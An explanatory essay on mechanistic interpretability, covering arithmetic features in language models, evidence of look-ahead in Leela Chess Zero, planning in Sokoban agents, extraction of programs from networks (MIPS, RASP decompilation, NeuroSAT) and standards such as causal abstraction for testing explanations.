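Nikankin and co-authors (2024) studied short arithmetic problems in several language models, including Llama 3. Many of the neurons that affected the answers responded to a simple property of an operand or the result, such as falling within a certain range or leaving a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Each neuron raises the probability of all the answers that fit its property. For 226 − 68, suppose one neuron raises the probability of answers between 150 and 180, another of answers that end in 8, and a third of answers below 165. Only 158 fits all three, though none of the neurons carries out the subtraction.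 Removing neurons of one type reduced accuracy most on the problems their property covers, which is good evidence that the models rely on these neurons.

Lindsey and co-authors (2025) used a form of transcoder to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates the sum. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and determines that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the units and carrying the one, as many texts do.

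The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in passages with no written sum, such as those where the model had to work out a year from a journal's volume number. Its rule covers only one pair of final digits, but the model uses it wherever that pair has to be added.

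## Does a network trained on the results of a search learn to search?

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a tree search, and the network learns from what the search finds. The network also plays well without the search. A Lichess bot that used only a Leela network's move probabilities reached ratings over 2600. Such a network might rely on many heuristics, or it might have learned to work out later moves inside its layers.

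### How the search produces the labels

Leela's network has two outputs. The *policy* gives a probability for every legal move, and the *value* gives the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The engine uses both in a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. Each round starts from the current position and follows, at every step, the move with the highest score:

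score = Q + c × P × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average result the search has found so far after the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the move's policy probability, and c controls how much the search explores. When a round reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the average for each move that led there.

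Suppose there are two legal moves and c is 2. The policy gives a quiet move a probability of 90% and a sacrifice 10%. After 16 rounds, the quiet move has 12 visits and an average result of 0.1, while the sacrifice has 4 visits and an average of 0.6. Their scores are 0.65 and 0.76, so the next round explores the sacrifice. The search can therefore correct a poor first guess by the policy.

The shares of visits become the policy's training labels. If the search stopped here, the label would be 75% for the quiet move and 25% for the sacrifice. The policy cannot run the search itself and has to predict these shares from the position in a single pass through its layers.

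This isn't ideal training for a network that will play without a search. Miłosz and colleagues point out that visit shares are only a noisy guide to which move gives such a network the best chance of winning. The training positions also come from games played with the search, and the network would reach different positions without it because it would play less well.

### Three tests for look-ahead

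*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a Leela network represents its own future moves and uses them to choose the current one. Like BT4, this network has 15 layers and a vector for each square. A move's probability depends on the final vectors of just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about future moves in the vectors of the squares those moves involve.

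Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved but a much smaller Leela network found difficult. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives mate on h4. They count each side's turn separately, so the rook's move is the third.

Their first test used *activation patching*, which measures how much a network's answer depends on one part of its activations. For each puzzle they made a "corrupted" board by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose a change that spoiled the winning move but hardly affected the small network's move probabilities, so that simple heuristics would mostly miss it. They then ran the large network on both boards, copied the vector for one square at one layer from the corrupted run into the normal run, and let the later layers continue.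 If the winning move's probability drops sharply, the original vector held information the network needed.

They measured the drop in log odds:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

In the early layers, the altered square mattered most, because the two runs hardly differed anywhere else. In the last layers, the most important square was the one where the first move lands, which the output stage reads directly. In the middle layers, the third move's landing square became unusually important. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

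The second test cut links between squares. One attention head, L12H12, often passes information from the third move's landing square to the first's. The weight on this link is one of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

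Other heads mostly connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the type of piece that makes the third move and blocked the information they carried away from that move's landing square. For a rook move, this should hide what the rook would attack from its new square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking heads for other types of piece had little effect.

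The third test was a probe that predicts where the third move lands. It gives every square y a score

score(y) = (U·h_y) · (V·h_t)

where h_y is the vector for that square, h_t is the vector for the first move's landing square, and U and V are tables of learned weights. The highest-scoring square was correct for 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% when the probe read a network with random weights.

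Together, the probe and the interventions make a good case for look-ahead in these puzzles. But the puzzle selection favoured sacrifices, and the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection. The effects were generally much weaker when the two squares differed. In those puzzles, removing L12H12's link from the third move to the first had a smaller effect than removing all its other weights.

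### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the network's choice of move in most types of puzzle. The effect was small for the seventh move, and a probe did only slightly better on the trained network than on a random one, so seven moves seems close to the limit.

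Cruz also sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. L12H12 was the most important head when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the third move lands elsewhere. It mattered less for other patterns, and for some, no head stood out. In longer puzzles, L12H12 also passed information back from the fifth move to the first or third, usually when the moves just before formed the same capture pattern. It therefore seems to respond to this pattern wherever it occurs in the line. L12H12 was more active in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more active in the other lines.

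To test whether the network considers more than one line, Cruz looked for puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and predicted, with fairly high confidence, how both lines would continue. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met these and several other conditions. Patching the third move of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, as one would expect if the network's choice depends on the later consequences of both moves. But the effects were smaller than in the single-line tests, and Cruz's detailed results cover groups of only 36 to 111 puzzles.

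### Why this is not yet a search

A general search can evaluate and compare the outcomes of different lines in any position. The evidence from Leela covers parts of that process in selected puzzles. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares lines. Cruz's experiment shows that rival lines affect each other, but not how the network evaluates either one.

The network might instead recognise a familiar combination as a whole. A knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook mate on h4 could be stored as one pattern that includes both squares. Patching h4 would then disrupt the pattern, cutting the link would weaken it, and a probe could read the third move from it, even if the network never computed the position after the pawn's capture. Cruz says the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

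The rook, bishop and knight heads are some evidence against pure recognition, because they seem to provide information about what a piece would attack after a future move. The reuse of L12H12 at different points in a line also suggests something more general than a list of memorised combinations. But a collection of reusable patterns could explain both findings, and it would also explain why the results depend so much on the type of puzzle.

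A little evidence comes from another chess network, Maia-3, which imitates human players and takes a rating as an input. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed its attention heads one at a time and calculated the average layer at which they affected a move. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved this average deeper. If the extra skill came from a longer internal search, the shift might be larger for longer mates. Compared with the best other move in the same position, the extra shift was 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error. It was 0.51 for knight forks of the king and queen. This is weak evidence about Leela, which was trained differently, and a search need not use deeper layers for longer lines.

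Jenner and colleagues suggest that the searchless ChessBench student may also have learned to look ahead, since its design and strength are similar to those of the network they studied, but they did not test this.

### Solutions that the last layers drop

The *logit lens* sends a middle layer's activations through the output stage to see what the network would answer at that depth. This works because each layer of a transformer adds its results to the vectors it receives, so the remaining layers can be skipped. Leela's network also rescales its vectors after every addition. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, revised 2026) therefore removes what the later layers would add but keeps the rescaling.

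This gave them a complete set of move probabilities at each depth, which they could use to play games. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14:

| Where the moves are read | Elo in a tournament between layers |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (final output) | 2268 |

The middle layers play badly, but they sometimes find a winning move that the final output does not choose. Sandmann and colleagues call these cases "forgotten puzzles". They collected 8,648 of them, and 23,601 puzzles that the network solved, using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. They required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the correct earlier moves had been played, to make sure it could continue the winning line.

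The network still showed signs of look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and cutting the single link in L12H12 lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first just before the last layer's feed-forward neurons, the final step before the output stage.

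The correct lines involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was responsible. They took concepts such as king safety from Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation and measured how much each layer's preferred moves would change them:

preference for a concept = sum over legal moves of (probability of the move × change in the concept after it)

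The late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. The researchers then *steered* the network by adding a fixed vector to its activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. They calculated this vector from ordinary positions, not puzzles. The best version reduced the weight given to the opponent's threats at layer 13, and it recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Vectors in random directions helped far less.

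### Did a preference for safety override the search?

The middle layers may never have solved these puzzles in a meaningful sense. Most of the correct moves were checks (76.9%) and captures (77.9%), and the early and middle layers tend to favor aggressive moves. A layer that favors checks will pick many of the correct moves without representing why they work, and a later layer that drops such a move may be making a sensible correction.

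The look-ahead results make this unlikely to be the complete explanation, but it could still explain many puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues cut the link in L12H12 in the forgotten puzzles where patching had found look-ahead and the right move still ranked first at layer 13. The move lost first place in 29.9% of them. In the rest, the network may have used other look-ahead links, or it may have ranked the move first for a simpler reason.

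In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network's value output gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. Getting these values requires making each move on the board and running the network again on the new position, which amounts to one step of external search. The result shows that the network can recognise the better position once it is on the board, but not that it did so while choosing the move.

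The steering result also has more than one explanation. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and to fail 129 it had previously solved. It recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in this set, but also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved, which made up nearly half of the 519 gains. Steering therefore does more than remove an override. It probably makes the network generally more aggressive, which helps on puzzles because they so often reward a sacrifice. This need not help in ordinary games. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a network on puzzles alone, it became better at solving them but much weaker at playing games.

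Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the training labels were at fault, since these come from a search and not from puzzle solutions. They ran the search from Leela's training on the forgotten puzzles, and on average 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. The search would have given the right answer, so the network failed to imitate it. These positions probably never occurred in training, and the last layer's preferences may be good ones for the positions that did, because that layer raises the network's rating by about 600 points.

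In some of the failures, the network may also have only narrowly preferred the wrong move. Miłosz and colleagues found that when a newer Leela network failed a puzzle, it ranked the solution second 71% of the time. They then trained it further through self-play without search, rewarding it for results and penalising it for abandoning moves it had originally considered promising. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. The newly solved puzzles were ones it had only narrowly failed before, and none were puzzles where it had originally given the solution a probability below about 5%. The experiment doesn't show whether a preference for safety caused the mistakes that training corrected.

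Sandmann and colleagues conclude that finding an algorithm inside a network is not enough to predict what the network will do. That holds even if safety is only part of the explanation. The signs of look-ahead were similar in puzzles the network solved and puzzles it failed, so we can't use them alone to predict its answer. We also need to know how the last layers combine look-ahead with everything else. Lin and colleagues traced a similar failure in another Leela network, which used the right tactical information but still ranked another move above the mate.

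### A fuller account of planning in Sokoban

Researchers have got much further with networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes through a maze onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. These networks learned from rewards, not by imitating a search. They are also recurrent, which lets them improve a plan over several steps.

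In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to read from the network the direction in which the player will next push a box off each square. Together, the predictions form a map of planned routes. In the examples they examined, these routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changed when a first attempt ran into an obstacle. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the plans became more accurate.

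They also changed the network's plans directly. In levels with a short and a long route for a box, they added the probes' vectors to the activations to mark the short route as unused and start the box along the long one. Doing this at the last layer made the network solve the level by the long route 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% when they added random vectors.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) shows how the weights of a similar network build such plans. The network's activations form 96 grids, called *channels*, with one number for each square of the board. Of these, 59 represent paths. If a "right" channel for boxes is active on a square, the network plans to push a box right from that square. Some weights then extend the path by activating the same channel on the next square to the right. Others extend it backwards from the target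 or turn it in a new direction.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same weights pass these activations back along the path, which erases it so another route can replace it. If two routes remain, their directions suppress each other until only the stronger one is left. The network usually takes the shorter route because it connects a box to a target first, although no channel stores its length.

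Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by clearing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, which reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while clearing 37 random path channels reduced it by 41.3%. They also expected stronger extension weights to support longer paths. After they multiplied those weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. The account is partial because 21 channels have no clear interpretation, but the main parts of the mechanism also appeared in four other networks trained from different starting points.

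Researchers have evidence that Leela represents future moves and that these representations affect its choice of move, but they have no comparable account of how it builds a line of play or rejects a bad one. The Sokoban results are also a reason for caution about Leela's future-move probe. Taufeeque and colleagues redirected the player in 53.2% of cases by changing the player's path channels directly, but in only 20.7% by making changes based on an earlier probe. That probe had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

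## Can the learned rules be written out as a program?

The account of the Sokoban network is in words. A program would be stricter, because anyone can run it and compare its answers with the network's. The usual score is *match accuracy*, the share of inputs on which the extracted program and the network give the same answer, so a program that reproduces the network's mistakes scores higher than one that corrects them.

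### Rules from questions and answers

Early researchers searched for logical rules that fitted a network. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, explains why this was difficult. A rule can require each yes-or-no input to be "yes", require it to be "no" or leave it out, so a network with 20 inputs has about 3.5 billion possible rules. Many methods also treated each neuron as either on or off, but neurons in trained networks often output values in between.

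Craven's alternative, Trepan, uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works on any classifier. It generates inputs, runs the network on them and fits a decision tree to the outputs. A single test in the tree can be "are at least two of these three conditions true?", which replaces three ordinary rules. The trees agreed closely with their networks.

In 2018, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav did something similar for recurrent networks that accept or reject strings. Their method tests strings on the network and builds a finite automaton that gives the same answers, revising the automaton whenever it finds a string on which the two disagree.

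Trees and automata of this kind describe a network's behaviour, but its mechanism may be different. For example, the two-state automaton for parity would match both a network that flips a stored value at every 1 and a network that counts the ones and then checks whether the total is even.

### Reading the states of a recurrent network

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) extracted programs from the activations of small recurrent networks. Their method, MIPS, searches for the smallest network that solves a task perfectly, then records its activation vectors on many inputs. If the vectors form tight clusters or a regular grid, MIPS relabels them as bits or whole numbers. For example, activations of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS then writes the network's update rule as a table of old states,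 inputs and new states, and searches for a short formula that reproduces it.

One network learned to add two binary numbers, reading a pair of digits at a time from the right. Its activations formed four clusters, which MIPS interpreted as two bits, the latest output digit and a carry. The extracted program updates them as follows:

output = 1 if one or all three of the carry and the two new digits are 1, otherwise 0

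new carry = 1 if at least two of those three are 1, otherwise 0

This program is a ripple-carry adder, the binary version of carrying the one. Michaud and colleagues proved that it correctly adds binary numbers of any length, but their proof does not cover the network.

MIPS also has to remove differences in weights that don't affect the network's answers, as ARC did by rescaling neurons. For a network that adds up the last five numbers, the extracted program then stores five numbers and adds them, but if this step is skipped, the program contains constants such as 198 and 483.

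The networks had learned all 62 tasks perfectly, and MIPS solved 32 of them. In some failures, noise in the activations put a few wrong numbers in the table, so no simple formula fitted it. In others, such as on the task of finding the more common of two digits, the network stored information as continuous quantities instead of separate states. MIPS also failed on the running maximum, which ARC had found by hand in a network trained on a different task.

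The four clusters are good evidence that the adding network stores a carry. The formulas are less certain to describe how it works, because MIPS chooses the cluster labels that give the shortest program, and the network may compute the same table by a longer procedure.

### Select, aggregate and element-wise operations

A transformer has no single state that it updates after every symbol, so its rules need a different kind of program. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, designed a dialect of RASP and a method for translating, or *decompiling*, ordinary trained transformers into it. Others had already recovered RASP programs from transformers that were made by compiling such programs.

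A program in the dialect starts with two variables, which hold the symbol at each position and the number of the position. It builds new variables with three operations:

- *Select* gives each pair of positions a relevance score.
- *Aggregate* turns the scores into weights and averages some variable over the current and earlier positions.
- An *element-wise* operation applies the same function at every position separately.

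Select and aggregate together do the work of an attention head:

score(i, j) = q(i) · A · k(j)

result(i) = sum over positions j up to i of weight(i, j) × v(j)

Here q, k and v are variables already defined in the program, and A is a table of numbers. Element-wise operations replace the neurons between attention steps. At the end, the program converts its variables into a score for each possible output.

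Suppose the task is to find the most frequent letter in b, a, c, a. If we ignore the markers at the start and end, aggregating the letters with equal weights gives 50% a, 25% b and 25% c. The program then only has to output the letter with the largest share.

### From 16 million lines to three

The method starts by translating the transformer literally into a program. At each position, the transformer's first vector is the sum of a part for the symbol and a part for the position. An attention score multiplies two such vectors, so it splits into four terms, just as (a + b)(c + d) does. Each term becomes a select operation, with a table calculated from the network's weights. Each layer adds more parts to the sum, so the number of lines in the program grows exponentially with the number of layers. A one-layer network with four heads that finds the most frequent letter became a program of 56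 lines, and a four-layer network for the same task became one of 16,201,616 lines.

Splitting vectors into parts fails at *layer normalisation*, the step where a transformer divides each vector by a measure of its own spread, because the spread of a sum can't be divided among its parts. Huang and colleagues therefore replace this division with multiplication by a fixed number, chosen to change the network's answers as little as possible. The translation is exact only if this replacement changes nothing.

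The next step is to prune the program by intervention. Each connection in the network gets an adjustable gate, and a closed gate replaces whatever would have passed through with a constant. A training program then minimises

difference from the original outputs + λ × number of open gates

where a larger λ gives a shorter program but usually a worse match. The method never writes out all 16 million lines. It prunes connections between whole components first and splits only the remaining ones into separate lines.

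Finally, the method tries to replace each table or function with a simple one from a library, such as "same symbol", "previous position" or "keep only the largest entry". Both letter-counting programs shrank to the same three lines, which average the letters to get each letter's share, turn the shares into scores and output the letter with the highest score.

Some short programs are harder to read, because a single line can contain thousands of numbers. In the published programs, the library replaced only 34% of select operations and 19% of element-wise ones. A person has to interpret the rest from pictures of tables or from sample inputs and outputs.

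### What the extracted programs do

Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150 to see which showed *length generalisation*, meaning correct behaviour on inputs longer than any in training. Some researchers had conjectured that transformers do this on tasks with a short RASP program, which would apply the same operations at any length.

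The tasks included 11 algorithmic problems and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. For the languages, the network had to list which symbols could come next. Huang and colleagues kept the network that generalised best on each task and counted decompilation as a success if some program had a match accuracy of at least 90%:

| | Tasks with length generalisation | Of these, decompiled | Tasks without it | Of these, decompiled |
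|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic problems | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The program for sorting has five lines. Given 10, 15, 4, 9 and a separator, it writes the sorted list one number at a time. The select operation compares the last symbol written with every number in view, and gives the highest scores to numbers slightly above it. After aggregation, an element-wise operation keeps only the number with the largest share:

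| Last symbol | Where most of the weight goes | Next output |
|---|---|---|
| Separator | 4, the smallest number | 4 |
| 4 | 9, the next number up | 9 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 15 | Spread out, since no number is larger | End marker |

This is closer to selection sort, which repeatedly takes the smallest remaining number, than to bubble sort or merge sort. But instead of keeping track of which numbers remain, it looks for the next number above the last one it took. A list with two 4s should therefore come out with only one, which would be easy to test. The training lists contained no repeats, so training didn't penalize this mistake.

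Another program copies lists without repeats. It labels each position with the symbol before it, then finds the position whose label matches the last symbol written and copies the symbol there. To copy 14, 23, 6, it writes 14, finds the position labelled 14, and writes the 23 there. This method fails if 14 occurs twice with different numbers after it. Consistent with this, the network trained to copy strings made from only two different symbols was one of the three that did not generalise.

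One of the formal languages consists of strings of brackets that open and close correctly and never nest more than four deep. A programmer would keep a counter, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. The extracted program instead averages the symbols so far, which gives only proportions. It recovers the depth by comparing these with the share of the start marker, which occurs exactly once. For example, if two opening brackets and one closing bracket follow the marker, the marker's share is 1/4, the opening brackets' is 2/4 and the closing bracket's is 1/4. Opening minus closing is 1/4, the same as one marker, so the depth is 1. Another bracket may open if the difference is less than four times the marker's share, and the string may end if the difference is zero.

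Different networks often decompiled to similar programs. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks to find the most frequent letter, changing only the random starting point. The pruned networks had seven different patterns of connections, but all ten gave the same program. For copying lists in which only pairs of neighbouring symbols are unique, seven decompiled networks gave four different programs.

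### Does a failure describe the network or the method?

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the networks rather than to their method. They argue that a network that can't handle longer inputs probably relies on a tangle of heuristics, so there is no short program to find. As evidence, they report that when they restored the original layer normalisation in the networks that had failed and pruned them again, most still needed a large share of their connections to match their original answers.

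Other results suggest that the method is responsible for some failures. Huang and colleagues could decompile networks for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep, but not the network for brackets nested up to three deep, even though it made no mistakes in the length tests. It would be strange if only that network lacked a readable rule. The replacement for layer normalisation had changed its answers too much, and the same thing happened with the other four languages where a network generalised but decompilation failed. (For one of those four, theory does predict that no short program of this type exists.)

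The link between generalising and decompiling is also looser across repeated training runs. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks on each of the eight algorithmic tasks. Of these 80 networks, 56 generalised and 56 could be translated into a program, but at least three networks in each group were not in the other.

Whether a network can be decompiled also depends on the input lengths used in the test. Six networks were almost perfect on inputs of training length and poor on the longest ones. When Huang and colleagues required a match only on inputs of training length, they could decompile three of the six. Those three had a readable method for the inputs they handled well, but the original test had counted them as failures because they behaved erratically on longer inputs. The other three still did not match at all.

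Huang and colleagues accept that their method can miss a short program, so a successful decompilation is much stronger evidence about a network than a failed one.

Even a successful program doesn't fully explain its network. The sorting program matched its network on 95% of lists after pruning and on 90% after its tables were simplified. A list counts as a match only if every number in the output is the same, so if errors were independent, a 90% match on lists of 70 numbers would mean agreement on more than 99.8% of individual outputs. But for a task with a single output, a 90% match leaves one answer in ten unexplained. The final, most readable versions of some programs fell below the threshold, and one matched its network on only 80% of inputs.

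All the networks were small, with at most four layers, and each had learned a single task. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model would reduce to a short program, but suggest that the model might contain readable sub-programs for particular tasks.

### A readable algorithm from NeuroSAT

Researchers have also written out a network's rules without an automatic translator, by looking for concepts that human programmers use. The network, NeuroSAT, learned *satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "x or not y or not z", all of which must be true.

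Selsam and co-authors trained NeuroSAT, a graph neural network, on millions of random formulas with 10 to 40 variables. An exact solver labelled each formula as satisfiable or not. Although the labels never included a solution, researchers can often read one from the network's activations. According to *Learning Interpretable Heuristics for WalkSAT* (2023), NeuroSAT classified 85% of formulas correctly and solved 70% of the satisfiable ones.

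NeuroSAT keeps a vector of 128 numbers for each variable, each variable's negation and each clause, and updates these vectors over many rounds. *Concept Learning in the Wild* (Shoham, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) found that two directions account for about 98% of the variation in the vectors. The sign of a variable's vector along the main direction shows whether the variable is currently true or false, and the distance from zero is related to a concept called *support*.

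A variable supports a clause if it is the only one making the clause true. If x, y and z are all true, then x supports "x or not y or not z", because the other two parts are false. The number of clauses a variable supports is therefore the number that would become false if the variable were changed. People had already used this concept to design heuristics for satisfiability.

When NeuroSAT solved difficult formulas, 92% of variables with a support of three lay within the expected range along the main direction, compared with 61% in runs that ended far from a solution. The activations therefore recorded support more clearly when NeuroSAT found a solution, but this correlation doesn't show whether the clearer record led to the solution or the reverse. Shoham and colleagues did not edit the activations to find out.

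The geometry suggests how the network could use support. A variable near zero needs only a small change to switch between true and false, while a variable with high support is far from zero and tends to stay there. After the early rounds, NeuroSAT mostly changed variables with low support.

Shoham and colleagues summarised the network as an algorithm:

1. Give each variable the value that makes most of its appearances true.
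2. Work out the support of every variable over about 30 rounds.
3. In each later round, pick a variable at random, favouring those with low support, and switch its value.

The first step matches NeuroSAT's first round almost exactly. The second step leaves out a lot, because in the rounds it describes, the network also switches tens of variables at a time and gets closer to a solution. Shoham and colleagues make no claim about how the network chooses these variables. They present the algorithm as a guide to the network's principles rather than an exact copy, and they don't report how accurately it matches the network.

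Even this partial account suggests that the student's method differs from its teacher's. Exact solvers usually set variables a few at a time and back up when they reach a contradiction. NeuroSAT seems to start with a complete guess and repair it.

WalkSAT, a human-designed heuristic, also repairs a guess, by picking a false clause at random and switching one of its variables. Shoham and colleagues changed WalkSAT's rule to imitate NeuroSAT. Two-thirds of the time, their version switches a variable that appears in a false clause and has no support. Otherwise, it switches a variable with a support of one. Their version approached a solution about 1.5 times faster than WalkSAT on random formulas with 1,500 variables.

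Part of that gain comes from using support, which programmers already knew about. An existing variant of WalkSAT, which switches variables with no support whenever it can, performed between the two. NeuroSAT needed fewer rounds than any of them, so the new rule doesn't capture everything that makes the network effective.

Shoham and colleagues also trained a simpler network, with 91% fewer weights, to reproduce NeuroSAT's vectors. They describe its performance as identical to NeuroSAT's, but in their detailed results it found solutions to the hardest random formulas 16% of the time, compared with 43% for NeuroSAT.

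### Networks that imitate strong branching

Integer programming would be another natural place to extract a rule. The task is to find the best solution that satisfies a set of constraints when some quantities, such as the number of trucks on each route, must be whole numbers. A solver first ignores the whole-number requirement. If the best solution then uses 2.5 trucks on a route, the solver splits the problem into one version with at most two trucks and another with at least three, and repeats the process on each.

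The choice of which quantity to split on strongly affects the size of the search. *Strong branching* tries each candidate before each split and measures how much it would help. This keeps the search small, but *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Exact Classical Solvers in Mixed Integer Continuous Optimization* (2025) notes that it takes too much computation to use at every step. In 2019, Gasse and co-authors trained a graph neural network to imitate strong branching's choices with less computation.

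*Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching* (2026) notes that this network outperformed the default settings of SCIP, an established solver, and worked on larger problems than those in its training data. It also describes networks of this kind as large black boxes, and nobody appears to have extracted a readable branching rule from one. Researchers can instead fit a small formula directly to strong branching's choices. The formula might agree with the network most of the time, but it would be fitted to strong branching separately from the network, so its terms need not correspond to anything the network computes.

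## What would show that an explanation is right and complete?

Researchers test explanations of networks in several ways, from comparing outputs to proving a theorem about the weights. Each test rules out some wrong explanations but has known failures.

### Outputs and interventions

The weakest standard is that the explanation predicts the network's outputs. For extracted programs, match accuracy measures this. If a network uses merge sort, bubble sort is the wrong explanation but would still predict the network's output for every possible list.

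A stronger standard is that the explanation predicts what happens when someone changes the network's activations. Suppose a language model adds two-digit numbers as people do on paper, carrying a one when the units come to more than 9. Its activations should then record whether there is a carry. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so copying the activations that record this from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. We would not expect 81 from a model that adds in some other way.

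Interventions can still support conflicting explanations. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the supposed matrix products from a network that combines permutations, its answers got much worse, as their account predicted. Stander and colleagues then explained the same kind of network without matrix multiplication. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use this case to argue that researchers need explicit criteria for choosing between explanations.

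### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* makes the intervention test systematic. It requires a mapping from the network's activations to the variables of a program, such that a change to a variable has the same effect in the program as the corresponding change has in the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small example. The program receives four inputs, each 0 or 1, and compares two pairs:

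B₁ = 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if A₃ and A₄ are equal, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal, otherwise 0

The network's first layer has two neurons for each pair. Those for the first pair compute ReLU(A₁ − A₂) and ReLU(A₂ − A₁). If p is their sum and q is the sum for the other pair, the later layers compute

Y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

Here p is 0 if the first pair is equal and 1 otherwise, and q is defined the same way for the second pair. Y is 0.01 when exactly one pair is equal and 0 otherwise. The mapping therefore sets B₁ to 1 when the first pair's two neurons have the same activation, B₂ to 1 when the second pair's do, and C to 1 when Y is 0.

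The mapping also has to hold under interventions. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, only the first pair is equal, so C is 0. Replacing B₁ with its value from the input 1, 0, 0, 0, where the first pair is unequal, makes both pairs count as unequal, so C becomes 1. The same swap in the network copies the activations of the first pair's neurons from the run on 1, 0, 0, 0 into the run on 1, 1, 0, 1. That changes p from 0 to 1, and Y drops from 0.01 to 0, which stands for C = 1, as in the program. Researchers try many such swaps and report the share in which the network and program match.

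People chose these weights so that each variable would have its own neurons, but training tends to spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information. In a 2024 experiment that Geiger and colleagues recount, researchers trained a network on a version of this task and found no groups of neurons that matched B₁ and B₂. They did find a match after rotating the space of activations, which replaces individual neurons with new directions, such as the sum and difference of two neurons. Their method, *distributed alignment search*, learns these directions by adjusting them until swaps along them have the effects that the program predicts.

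### Control without use

The search can also create a connection that the network does not use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed this with a rule that no competent language model should follow, in which a sentence about a man takes "is" and one about a woman takes "are". They still found a direction in the model Pythia-1B along which swapping "man" for "woman" made a plural verb more likely.

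An example with two neurons shows how this can happen. Suppose the first neuron is at −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and has no effect on the verb. The second makes the verb plural when it is positive, and it is at −0.5 in both sentences. The activations are then (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). Swapping the first neuron alone doesn't change the verb. But a swap along the diagonal, the direction that mixes the two neurons equally, turns (−1, −0.5) into (0, 0.5). The verb becomes plural because the swap created a connection between gender and the verb that the network didn't have.

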